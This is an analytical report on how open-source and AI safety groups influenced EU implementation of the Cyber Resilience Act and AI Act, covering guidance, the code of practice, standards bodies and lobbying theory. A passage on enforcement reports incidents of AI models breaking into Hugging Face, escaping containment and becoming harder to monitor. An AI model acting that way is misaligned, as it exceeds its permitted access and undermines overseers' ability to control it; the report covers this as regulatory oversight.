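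The group also wrote a white paper on stewards. Its volunteers and staff went through every article that mentions stewards and found that the Act is written as if a steward imposes a security policy on a project, whereas many projects write their own and the steward only provides coordination and infrastructure. In *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act*, Rybczynska (2025) invited everyone to comment on the draft and estimated that reading it would take 15 minutes. Her invitation appeared on 18 November, two days before the deadline, which is short notice for people who work on open source at weekends.

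The finished paper is 25 pages long and applies only to projects that have a steward. According to heise, the group itself says most projects don't have one.

Its training has also had limited reach. By August 2026, people had completed the first two modules just over 225 times, according to *Minutes from the Cyber Resilience SIG meeting on 2026-08-17* (Rico, 2026). The working group has given foundations a regular way to work with officials, but most maintainers still don't know how the Act applies to them, according to the Linux Foundation's survey.

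### Regulators at FOSDEM

FOSDEM is free to attend, and officials now go there to answer developers' questions. The session on 1 February 2026 had speakers from the Commission, CEN-CENELEC, ETSI and the BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency. A Commission official who drafts much of the guidance also spoke on a panel there, recorded as *Sustaining FOSS*. This is an improvement on late 2022, when, by Fermigier's account, the responsible officials stayed away from a workshop on open source.

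Carl-Daniel Hailfinger, the BSI's speaker and an open-source maintainer, told non-commercial developers that they have no duties under the Act, even if a company builds their work into a commercial product. They don't have to fix bugs, list their components or respond within any set time.

Such sessions are good for explaining the law and finding out what confuses people. They can't change the text, and they mainly reach developers who can travel to Brussels or think to watch a recording. But the BSI also helps write the standards and chairs the group in which national enforcement authorities coordinate, so a maintainer who makes a good point to one of its staff has reached somebody who can use it.

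### What the July 2026 guidance settled

The Commission answered its first set of common questions in December 2025. It then published draft guidance on 3 March 2026, took comments from anyone until 13 April and released the final text on 27 July. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* highlights its 67 practical examples and calls it "non-binding". Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises the main answers on open source:

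| Situation | The Commission's answer |
|---|---|
| Several people work on a project | Those who publish it and have primary control over development and releases are responsible. Other contributors are not |
| Donations exceed the project's costs | A donation link does not show an intention to make a profit, unless donating is in effect the price of access |
| Users can buy support or training separately | This alone does not put the software on the market |
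| Only paying customers receive the source code | The software is not open source under the Act, whatever its licence |
| Users must hand over personal data | The software can count as being on the market, unless the data serves only security, compatibility or interoperability |
| A paid edition exists alongside a free one | An organisation is the steward of the free edition. An individual has no duties for it |

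The answer on donations matters most to the two volunteers, because the Act left open whether they could live on donations. The Commission interprets the Act as letting them accept the money, as long as people who don't donate get the same software.

The answer on support addresses perhaps the best objection to the 2022 draft. It is more generous than recital 15, under which only support sold at cost is clearly safe. The Commission may have changed its position during the consultation. Linklaters, in *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, read the March draft as saying that paid support could turn free software into a commercial product, while Orrick reports that merely offering support does not do so under the final text. This is weak evidence of a change, though, because the two firms may have emphasised different passages.

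Commenting on the Commission's draft guidance required no membership, and at least one volunteer group used the opportunity well. CPANSec looks after the security of CPAN, the main archive of libraries for the programming language Perl. In *CPANSec comments to Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act*, Nilsen suggested rearranging a flowchart to allow for a steward that maintainers own as a cooperative. This would give volunteers an alternative to a foundation financed by companies. It is unclear whether the Commission adopted the idea, but the comment shows that volunteers can contribute precise wording when a consultation is free and open.

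Open-source groups did not get everything they wanted. The Act sets no deadline for manufacturers to share their fixes with maintainers, and in August Rico wrote that this still concerned the working group. Without a deadline, a company could protect its own customers and leave everyone else who uses the component exposed for months. Of the groups' requests at this stage, a deadline would probably do the most for the public's security, but the Commission could hardly have added one through guidance, which can't create a duty that the law does not contain.

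### One company, two editions

Many open-source businesses publish a free "community" edition of their program and sell another edition with nearly the same code. A company might stop publishing the free edition if it counted as the manufacturer of that edition too. The Commission has answered that the company is the manufacturer of the edition it sells and the steward of the one it gives away.

Regular contact with officials gave the foundations' staff a good idea of the answer about eight months before the public saw a draft. In July 2025, Maris told an Eclipse Foundation mailing list that, from his discussions with officials, he expected the two editions to count as separate products. Another participant replied that they had argued for this since late 2022 or early 2023.

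The wording of the Act gives this answer little support. In a September 2026 article for the French site LinuxFr, Fermigier compared two language versions of the definition of a steward:

- In English, a steward is a legal person "other than a manufacturer". Fermigier takes this to mean that a company that manufactures any product can't be a steward at all.
- In French, it is a legal person "autre que le fabricant", or "other than the manufacturer". He takes this to mean the manufacturer of the supported product. A company could then make one product and be the steward of another, but could not be both for the same product.

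All 24 language versions have equal legal force. Fermigier concludes that the Commission has gone further than either of these, because it lets one company have both roles for two editions of the same program.

His reading of the English version may be too strict. A company is a manufacturer only in relation to particular products, so "a manufacturer" could mean the manufacturer of the software in question. The French version is also less of an obstacle if the two editions are separate products, as the Commission assumes, but that is a bold assumption when their code is almost identical. When language versions differ, the Court of Justice normally looks at the purpose of the law, and both sides could find support in the Act's purpose.

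A company that relies on the guidance is therefore taking a legal risk. The Commission can revise it without asking Parliament or the Council, and courts don't have to follow it. If a court decided that the company was the manufacturer of both editions, it would have a manufacturer's full duties for the free one and lose a steward's protection from fines. Authorities would probably hesitate to punish someone for following the Commission's advice, but a competitor or an injured customer might still sue. Open-source groups could remove the doubt by persuading legislators to add a clearer definition when they next amend the Act.

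The effect on security is mixed. The two editions share most of their code, so work on the paid one will usually benefit the free one. But the company has no legal duty to keep updating the free edition for five years. If it stops sooner, this will mainly affect people who can't afford the paid edition.

### Reporting attacks since September 2026

Manufacturers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. If attackers exploit a flaw in the compression library inside a router, the router company must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. According to Fermigier, the company must report a flaw in a component only if its product contains the vulnerable code and that code can run.

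The volunteers don't have to report anything, but the router company may still send them an urgent message. OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) expects manufacturers to ask projects for information and help. The volunteers are free to ignore the message, though most maintainers would probably want to fix a flaw that attackers were already using. Stewards' duties start in December 2027.

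Companies file their reports on a single platform run by ENISA, which sends them to the responsible national response team. The platform opened on time but is basic. Users type their reports by hand into about twenty fields and can't attach files. A company's own software can't submit reports, and the working group noted in August that each organisation could have only two accounts. ENISA told the expert group in June that it might consider an automated interface for manufacturers once it had seen how much they used the platform.

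Voluntary reporting was also missing at the launch. This gap is more serious for open source because the Act lets anyone report a vulnerability or an attack, and a maintainer is sometimes the first to learn of one. ENISA plans to add voluntary reporting later. In the expert group, members asked whether stewards should use the platform at all, and ENISA left the question for further discussion. The foundations could raise such problems early, and expert group members were invited to test the platform in July, but the missing features were still not built in time.

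### Attestation and pay for maintainers

The voluntary security attestations in Article 25 could save manufacturers from each having to examine the same library. In June 2026 the Commission called them a priority and was waiting for the final report of a study it had requested from Null Point Studio. There was still no attestation scheme by mid-September.

Open-source developers have started their own project, the Eclipse Foundation's *Cyber Resilience Attestations*, to recommend what an attestation should contain and how others can check that it is genuine. On the working group's mailing list, they have discussed "light" and "heavy" versions. One participant wanted the Commission to confirm that a light attestation is enough for a manufacturer's due diligence on an open-source library, and suggested new BSI guidelines on secure development as a possible basis. A light version would be easier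 for a small project to produce but would give the manufacturer less information about whether the code is safe.

Public money for maintenance is further off. In early June 2026 the Commission adopted an Open Source Strategy that includes an Open Source Maintenance Instrument, to be funded from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. The EU's governments and Parliament have yet to agree on that budget. The Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* includes a plan to measure what share of the software on a list of critical dependencies the instrument supports. A small library can benefit only if it gets onto that list.

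Some national funding is available sooner. Hailfinger said at FOSDEM that the BSI already pays for security features in open-source software, and he described attestations as a real opportunity for maintainers. He also said that solving technical problems is easy compared with getting paid. For now, the two volunteers will have to review and release manufacturers' fixes in their spare time.

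## How much say have safety groups had in carrying out the AI Act?

Safety groups have taken part in most of the bodies that help carry out the AI Act, though AI companies have usually had better access. It is hard to identify a rule that the groups themselves changed. Individual experts who share some of their concerns have had more visible influence, because the Commission chose several of them to write its code of practice and advise on enforcement.

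Two kinds of organisation campaign for safety. Rights groups such as Article 19 and AlgorithmWatch work mainly on harms like discrimination and surveillance. The Future of Life Institute, The Future Society and Pour Demain focus on severe harm from the most capable models. Both want strict enforcement, but they don't always agree on which risks matter most.

### How experts drafted the code of practice

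The AI Act describes the duties of general-purpose model providers only in broad terms, and the code of practice explains in detail how to meet them. Companies can choose whether to sign the code. The Commission's AI Office started the drafting in September 2024.

*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) describes four working groups with expert chairs and nearly 1,000 participants from industry, civil society and academia. One group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should manage it internally.

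Thirteen independent experts developed the text, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. The chairs included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has often warned of catastrophic risks, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. No safety group could decide any wording, but Bengio's appointment meant that one of the drafters already took severe risks seriously.

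The chairs published a first draft in November 2024, a second in December and a third in March 2025. After each draft, participants sent written comments and could attend working-group meetings and plenary sessions before the chairs rewrote the text. The chairs prepared the final version in private. The Commission had planned to finish in May but published it on 10 July 2025 (DLA Piper, *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

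### Who could talk to the chairs

Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, investigated the process with LobbyControl, a similar group. The table summarises what Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports about the two levels of access.

| | Model providers | Other participants |
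|---|---|---|
| Organisations | Roughly 30, including 15 from the US | About 350 |
| Meetings with the chairs | Dedicated workshops, as well as the general meetings | General meetings, and one workshop for civil society after the third draft |
| Asking questions | Directly, in the workshops | In advance, on a platform where others voted for the questions they liked. The AI Office normally considered the top ten |
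| Responding during general meetings | They also had the workshops | Emojis, unless they had obtained a speaking slot |

Participants sometimes had to apply for a speaking slot before they had seen the document being discussed. The third draft arrived nearly a month late and without warning. Many civil society organisations relied on one or two people to follow everything, so unpredictable timing hurt them more than it hurt companies with policy departments. The AI Office had promised to send everyone the minutes of the provider workshops, but participants said it did not.

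Much of this account comes from critics of the process, some of them anonymous. But Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, who took part, described the restrictions on the record. She said officials told participants at the single civil society workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

Google, however, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. A lobby paper in the German parliament's register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, described the working groups as "led by members of civil society". The companies were outnumbered, but participants did not vote on the text, so speaking with the chairs probably gave a side more influence than having another hundred organisations attend a video call on mute.

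Providers would have to apply the measures and knew how their models worked, so there were reasons to talk to them separately. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise because the AI Act had not required the Commission to include civil society. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some participants praised the process as inclusive but found it too fast and technical to follow easily.

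Hugging Face, which had campaigned for the open-source exemption, could also attend the provider workshops because it develops models. A group of volunteers who only wanted to comment on safety would have had to submit a question and hope that others voted for it.

### Two measures from first draft to final text

The first draft of the code of practice listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that providers of the most capable models would have to assess. The chairs kept it there in the second draft but created a weaker category of additional risks, which providers only had to consider. Google and Microsoft then asked for large-scale illegal discrimination to be moved to the weaker category, using identical wording in lobby papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained.

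The third draft made that change, so a provider would have to check for discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The final text names four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have much more discretion in identifying them.

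The identical wording is good evidence that the two companies coordinated. They got the change they asked for, but this does not prove that they caused it. The chairs may have had a legal reason to make it, because the AI Act defines systemic risk as specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker systems can discriminate too.

Eight current and former members of Parliament objected to the third draft of the code of practice. Brando Benifei, who helped lead Parliament's negotiations on the Act, later said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights in the final version. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* also quotes him as saying that providers had obtained "important concessions". Politicians with direct access to the Commission may therefore have recovered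 some of what rights groups had lost.

The first draft called for independent experts to test the most capable models before release. The final text still requires outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A provider can do without them if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if the provider searched early enough and could not find anyone qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

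A person at an AI governance non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies resisted this measure, but far less than the rules on copyright. The second exception could be large, because few outsiders can competently test whether a model helps with biological weapons. Even so, the main requirement survived nearly eight months of lobbying and three rewrites. The chairs had included it from the start, so safety groups may have helped defend it but can't claim to have introduced it.

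Groups concerned with severe risks had more reason to be satisfied than rights groups, because they had long worked on three of the four compulsory risks, while discrimination was dropped from the list.

### Complaints about the code

Corporate Europe Observatory also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone, the lead contractor, was a Microsoft partner and won a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024. Accenture, which works closely with several model providers, had bought the second contractor, Intellera. The third, the think tank CEPS, had Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among its paying members. Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings, collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters.

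The people who summarise hundreds of comments can affect which ones a busy chair notices, but nobody has shown that the consultants left anything out. Christoph Demmke, a professor who has studied conflicts of interest for the European Parliament, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict but may be politically problematic. In June 2025 the two campaign groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

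The Commission had not answered the groups' questions by the time they published their findings. Wavestone said it had to protect its clients' privacy. Bengio and another chair, Nuria Oliver, had defended the code in late 2024, when the first draft came out. They argued that it would make providers, most of them from outside Europe, follow some basic rules and reduce risks they were best placed to deal with. Their defence did not address unequal access.

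Companies also had help from outside the drafting process. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the US government's mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the code. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access in the final weeks. WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, similarly complained about closed-door talks with industry. But WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* also calls the final text a significant step towards transparency and accountability.

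The imbalance continued after the code was finished. The AI Office chairs a Signatory Taskforce where companies that signed the code, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, can discuss how to apply it. Membership is limited to signatories, so safety groups that don't develop models can't join.

### Who writes the AI standards

The code covers general-purpose models. For high-risk systems, companies will mostly rely on harmonised standards. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, known as JTC 21, writes them. The two standards bodies do not publish its membership, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other websites for people who took part. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) gives a breakdown of the 143 people it found:

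| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other | 29 | 20% |

The list is incomplete, since the Commission says more than 200 experts take part. It may also overrepresent consultants, who have more reason than civil servants to advertise committee work on LinkedIn.

In January 2025 the Commission acknowledged that industry still made up the majority of the committee. But it later told the Ombudsman that, based on a March 2025 questionnaire, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

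Both counts could be right. If the 24 consultants on the campaigners' list had described themselves as independent, companies would have made up only 38% of the list. The questionnaire's results are behind a login, so outsiders can't check how it classified consultants. Readers can also learn little about safety groups from the Commission's figure, because it combines them with professors and government officials.

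At the final stage, national delegations vote on the draft standards, while the four societal partners, such as the consumer body ANEC, can only take part in discussions. A multinational company can join the national standards body in every country where it has an office. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, civil society held 4% of the places on France's AI committee and two of 89 on Britain's. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. Heads of delegation have to present the position agreed at home, but they usually also have time to help shape it.

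One expert recalled that people from seven countries raised their hands to make much the same point, and all turned out to have the same manager. By contrast, a non-profit's representative said it had taken nine months just to get access to the documents.

Civil society has a stronger position in JTC 21 than in most standards work. ANEC has experts in all its working groups, and the trade union confederation ETUC leads a group on inclusiveness. Organisations for children's rights and equality also take part. The EU pays ANEC an average of 1.37 million euros a year and ETUC 366,000 euros, but this money has to cover all their standards work, from toys to AI.

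### A standard that industry did not get

The best example of resistance to industry in JTC 21 concerns ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. An expert who sat on both the European and international committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that American technology companies pushed hard to use it for quality management under the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also editing the European one.

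Other experts objected to the international standard's definition of risk. The standard deals with risks to the organisation, while the AI Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company following the standard could have weighed harm to people against lost profit. The committee eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where the Act required something else. The Commission also concluded that the standard was unsuitable.

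The companies therefore lost on an important point, although the dispute delayed the work by more than a year. Safety groups may have contributed, but the published accounts do not show who raised the objection first. The Commission's view probably mattered most, because the Commission has to approve the standards.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about JTC 21 in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to have experts' affiliations and meeting minutes published, and to make consultants name their clients. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. The Court of Justice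 had ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the Commission must closely monitor work on them.

The Commission replied that it did monitor the work. Seven of its officials followed the committee, and in February 2025 it had reviewed all the drafts and found problems, such as requirements at the wrong level of detail. But it rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups. It argued that those rules make experts declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would shut out people from companies that make AI systems.

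This argument is not very convincing, because Cisco and Microsoft sit in the Commission's own expert group on the Cyber Resilience Act. It also does not explain why members of JTC 21 could not name their employers. On that point, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and was working to involve civil society more, but she still called for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The campaigners got a useful, detailed public explanation from the Commission, but no binding order to publish the membership.

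People outside the committee can comment on a draft standard during its public enquiry, even if they don't belong to a national standards body, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). By then the main choices have usually been made. Two academics, Karen Yeung and a co-author, Shaw, argue in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* that the Commission should itself oversee politically contentious requirements, in the form of common specifications. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do this for AI, but would reconsider if the standards proved inadequate.

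### The Advisory Forum

The Advisory Forum is the only body in which the AI Act guarantees civil society a formal advisory role, according to *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) by ECNL, a European non-profit law centre that has a seat on the Forum. The Forum advises the Commission and the AI Board, which represents national governments, and writes opinions when they ask for them. *The Advisory Forum* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that the Commission must also consult the Forum before requesting standards or drafting common specifications. The Commission doesn't have to follow the Forum's advice.

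The Commission chose 174 members from more than 700 applicants. Only 36 of them, about a fifth, represent registered non-profits. ECNL suggests that this falls short of the balance the Act requires between commercial and non-commercial interests. The figure is a rough guide to that balance, because universities may count as non-commercial without being registered as non-profits, and a business association can be a non-profit, as the Linux Foundation is.

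The Forum also started late. Applications closed in September 2025, but the Commission did not appoint the members until 1 June 2026, and they first met on 19 June. By then the Commission had worked on guidelines on prohibited practices and high-risk systems without the Forum's advice, and legislators had been negotiating the amendments that postponed the high-risk rules.

In April, 30 organisations and five individuals had complained about the delay in a letter that ECNL coordinated. In Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, they argue that without the Forum, a group needs established contacts and a presence near Brussels to have any influence, and that civil society groups with uncertain funding can't keep staff free without knowing when the Forum will start. The signatories were mostly rights groups, including Amnesty International, EDRi and AlgorithmWatch.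 The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, which later campaigned together for stricter enforcement, did not sign.

Open-source groups have at least one representative in the Forum. Open Future, a think tank that helped campaign for the open-source exemption in 2023, announced that Zuzanna Warso would represent it there (Open Future, 2026). ETSI has a permanent seat and has several open-source foundations as members, but it takes part as a standards body and does not represent them.

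On 16 November 2026 the Forum elected two co-chairs for two-year terms. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, represents non-commercial members. Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese AI company, represents commercial ones. Non-commercial members therefore have an equal share of the leadership, regardless of their share of the seats.

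According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, members also adopted their rules of procedure and split into groups to discuss AI companions or AI agents. The Forum has therefore barely begun to give advice, so it is too early to look for effects on the law.

### Sixty experts who represent nobody

The Scientific Panel's 60 members, by contrast, serve in a personal capacity. The Commission appointed them on the same day as the Forum's members. They advise on general-purpose models, including how to test them and which ones carry systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

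Unlike the Forum, the panel can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or should count as carrying systemic risk. The Commission then decides what to do. Alerts could matter most for dangerous open-weight models below the computing threshold.

The panel's leaders know the safety field well. Its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, helped build up Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and its vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has led The Future Society. Safety groups can expect both to understand their arguments but can't instruct them. This independence makes the panel's advice more credible, since a company can't dismiss it as one lobby's position. It also means the panel doesn't represent the public. People affected by AI can't replace the experts if they disagree with them about which risks are acceptable.

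### The first questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, when the AI Office sent several providers formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. They followed several incidents that summer, including one in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

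On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models had escaped control. The companies had to list every case in which a model had breached its containment, say whether it had affected the EU, and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessment and security. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

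This is the best evidence so far that independent safety expertise has affected enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms that the panel contributed to the questions, so we don't have to infer its influence from timing. But it is not yet clear whether the answers will lead either company to make changes it would not have made anyway.

### The campaign for stricter enforcement

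In November The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French safety group CeSIA sent an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the EU's heads of state and government. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them, as did researchers including Stuart Russell. Uuk summarises their demands in his newsletter, though he is not neutral, because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the same issues.

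The groups wanted the Commission to follow up its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also asked leaders to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. The letter cannot have prompted the Commission's first requests, because the Commission had already made them when the groups wrote it. Any effect it has will show in what the Commission does with the answers.

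The groups had reason to concentrate on the AI Act, because the Commission can fine a provider that breaks it. That month OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised to have mechanisms for shutting their systems down. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA said the call lacked enforcement power.

Safety groups are also trying to influence enforcement in less public ways. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) comments on the detailed procedure that the AI Office will follow when it investigates AI systems. Procedural rules get little press attention, but they can determine how quickly an investigation moves and what a company has to hand over.

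In the November letter, the groups' most practical demand was that the Commission be able to check providers' claims about computing power and test results for itself. Under the Act's strictest rules, it relies heavily on what providers declare about their own models. Checking those claims takes skilled staff, and the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October, critics were complaining about the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Unless the unit grows, the Commission will often have to take a company's word for how safe its model is, even if the panel asks good questions.

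## Can a volunteer community represent safety interests against industry?

Volunteer developers can give regulators good independent advice on safety, but they are unlikely to keep up with industry lobbying for long unless somebody pays for the work. Their success with the Cyber Resilience Act is only a partial model for AI safety, because open-source groups were trying to avoid duties that threatened them directly. AI safety groups want to impose duties on companies, for the benefit of people who mostly don't know the rules are under discussion.

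### Why ten companies can out-organise 100 million people

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups usually won't act together to pursue a common interest, even when every member agrees on the goal. If a campaign wins safer products, everyone gets them, including people who did nothing to help, so each person does best by leaving the work to others. But in a small group, one member may gain enough to pay for the whole campaign alone.

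In an invented example, a proposed safety rule would cost ten AI companies 2 million euros each and would be worth 1 euro to each of 100 million people. The rule is worth having, because the public would gain 100 million euros and the companies would lose 20 million. A campaign for or against it costs 500,000 euros.

Any one of the companies could pay for the whole campaign against the rule and still come out 1.5 million euros ahead if the campaign succeeded. With a one-in-four chance of success, a company paying alone would break even on average. If all ten split the cost, each pays 50,000 euros and breaks even with a 2.5% chance.

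Members of the public would need to give only half a cent each, and each would get back 200 times their share, compared with 40 times for a company. But nobody can collect half a cent from 100 million people, and nobody has a selfish reason to send it. If 500,000 people gave a euro each instead, they would only break even, while the other 99.5 million would get the same benefit for nothing.

Suppose every euro contributed raises the chance of success by the same amount, from zero with no money to certainty with 500,000 euros. An extra euro is then worth 4 euros to a company that gives it, but only 0.0002 cents to a member of the public who gives one.

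The problem remains even when the danger is more serious. If the rule were worth 1,000 euros to each person, a euro given to the campaign would still return only 0.2 cents to the giver. On these assumptions, giving would make financial sense only for someone whose own stake exceeded 500,000 euros, the cost of the whole campaign. People may therefore be quite worried about AI and still not pay anyone to address the risk.

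Companies also try to leave shared costs to each other. Olson expected small groups to spend less than would be best for them as a group, with the largest member paying more than its share. But members of a small group can bargain because each notices whether the others have paid, which nobody does in a group of millions. Olson (2008) observes in *collective action*, a dictionary entry that restates the theory, that no major country has an organisation for consumers' interests to which most consumers belong.

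### What a foundation changes

Some large groups do have lobbyists. Olson explained their lobbying as a by-product of services that people can only get by joining an organisation. Doctors, for example, join a professional association partly for its journals or insurance, and their fees also pay for its lobbying.

Open-source foundations fit this description fairly well. Suppose one already employs a lawyer and a policy officer, paid from sponsorship it attracts by hosting projects and running events. If their time covers 400,000 of the 500,000 euros, the foundation needs to find only another 100,000 and doesn't have to ask the public for anything.

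But the foundation still has to decide what its staff will work on. If a draft law would cost it 300,000 euros in paperwork, spending 100,000 to remove that duty is an easy decision. Spending the same amount on the safety rule would bring it almost nothing, although it might do so anyway because it believes in the cause. Paid staff therefore make a campaign possible but don't ensure that it serves the public. This matches the outcome of the Cyber Resilience Act, where the foundations' legal position is now much clearer but manufacturers still have no deadline for sharing their security fixes.

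Olson also noticed that an organisation can lobby for things its members dislike without losing them, as long as they still want its services. A project that depends on a foundation's free hosting is unlikely to leave over a position paper. Officials should therefore not treat a foundation's long list of members as evidence that those members support its policies.

Olson did not find his theory particularly useful for studying philanthropic groups, and people do campaign for strangers. A donor who cares about everyone's welfare would see the safety rule as a chance to spend 500,000 euros and produce benefits worth 100 million. Donations can therefore fund a safety organisation that its beneficiaries never would, but a few donors may then decide which dangers get attention.

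### Companies lose more often than the theory suggests

In *Interest group success in the European Union*, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) found that citizen groups were more successful than business on average, despite business's advantage in numbers and money in Brussels. The study uses the positions of more than a thousand organisations. They interviewed Commission officials about 70 legislative proposals from 2008 to 2010, as they explain in LSE's *Contrary to popular opinion business actors are less successful than citizen groups*.

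Success here means getting a favourable outcome, not necessarily causing it. An environmental group may succeed because the Commission and Parliament already wanted the same thing. In a later book, *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, Dür and his co-authors concluded more cautiously that business was no more influential than other interests. The sample also predates any serious attempt to regulate AI. Still, these results are good evidence that citizen groups can win.

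Dür and colleagues found that business could protect its interests when there was little conflict between interest groups or when Parliament had a limited role. Both conditions are common once a law has passed, because Parliament does not write technical standards or the AI Act's code of practice, and few outside groups have time to contest them. Safety groups will therefore probably do better while legislators are negotiating a law than after it passes. The code of practice offers some support for this, since rights groups seem to have reversed some of their losses only after members of Parliament intervened.

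Organisations also rarely win alone. Klüver's *Lobbying as a collective enterprise* (2013) attributes lobbying success to the information, citizen support and economic power of everyone on the same side. This helps small groups, because a volunteer with a good argument can benefit from an ally's money. It also makes it hard to tell how much credit volunteers deserve for the open-source campaign, which had some very large companies on its side.

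### When influence becomes capture

In 1971, the economist George Stigler described regulation as a product that politicians supply and industries buy with money, jobs and political support. The most valuable benefits to industry include subsidies, barriers to new competitors, restrictions on rival products and fixed prices. Drawing partly on Olson's reasoning, Stigler argued that voters have little incentive to follow regulations that cost each of them a small amount.

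Stigler's evidence was much weaker than his claim that industries obtain regulation for their own protection, as Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. He found that American states limited trucks more strictly where rail freight journeys were short, and concluded that railways had used the law against competitors. But rail journeys tend to be short in densely populated states, where heavy trucks endanger more people, so safety could also explain the limits. Within a decade or so, the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking, which is hard to reconcile with his theory.

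People still use a version of Stigler's argument against AI safety rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who rush to protect the public may expose it to capture, because they depend on the dominant technology companies for expertise. This is a stronger reason to find other experts than to have no rules, since the same companies also benefit when lawmakers do nothing.

To prove capture, Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, require three things:

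1. an account of the public interest that is specific enough for someone to show it is wrong
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
3. deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one, from weak capture, where lobbying has made a rule worse but the rule still does some good. They suspect weak capture is fairly common. The remedy is usually to repair the rule.

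The change in how the AI Act's code of practice treats large-scale discrimination meets part of this test. The shift and the companies' intent are clear, but it isn't clear that the companies caused the shift, because the Act's own definition of systemic risk could also explain it. A critic would also have to show that the public was worse off, given that other parts of the Act deal with discrimination. Even if all this were proved, it would be weak capture, because the rest of the code still requires useful work from companies.

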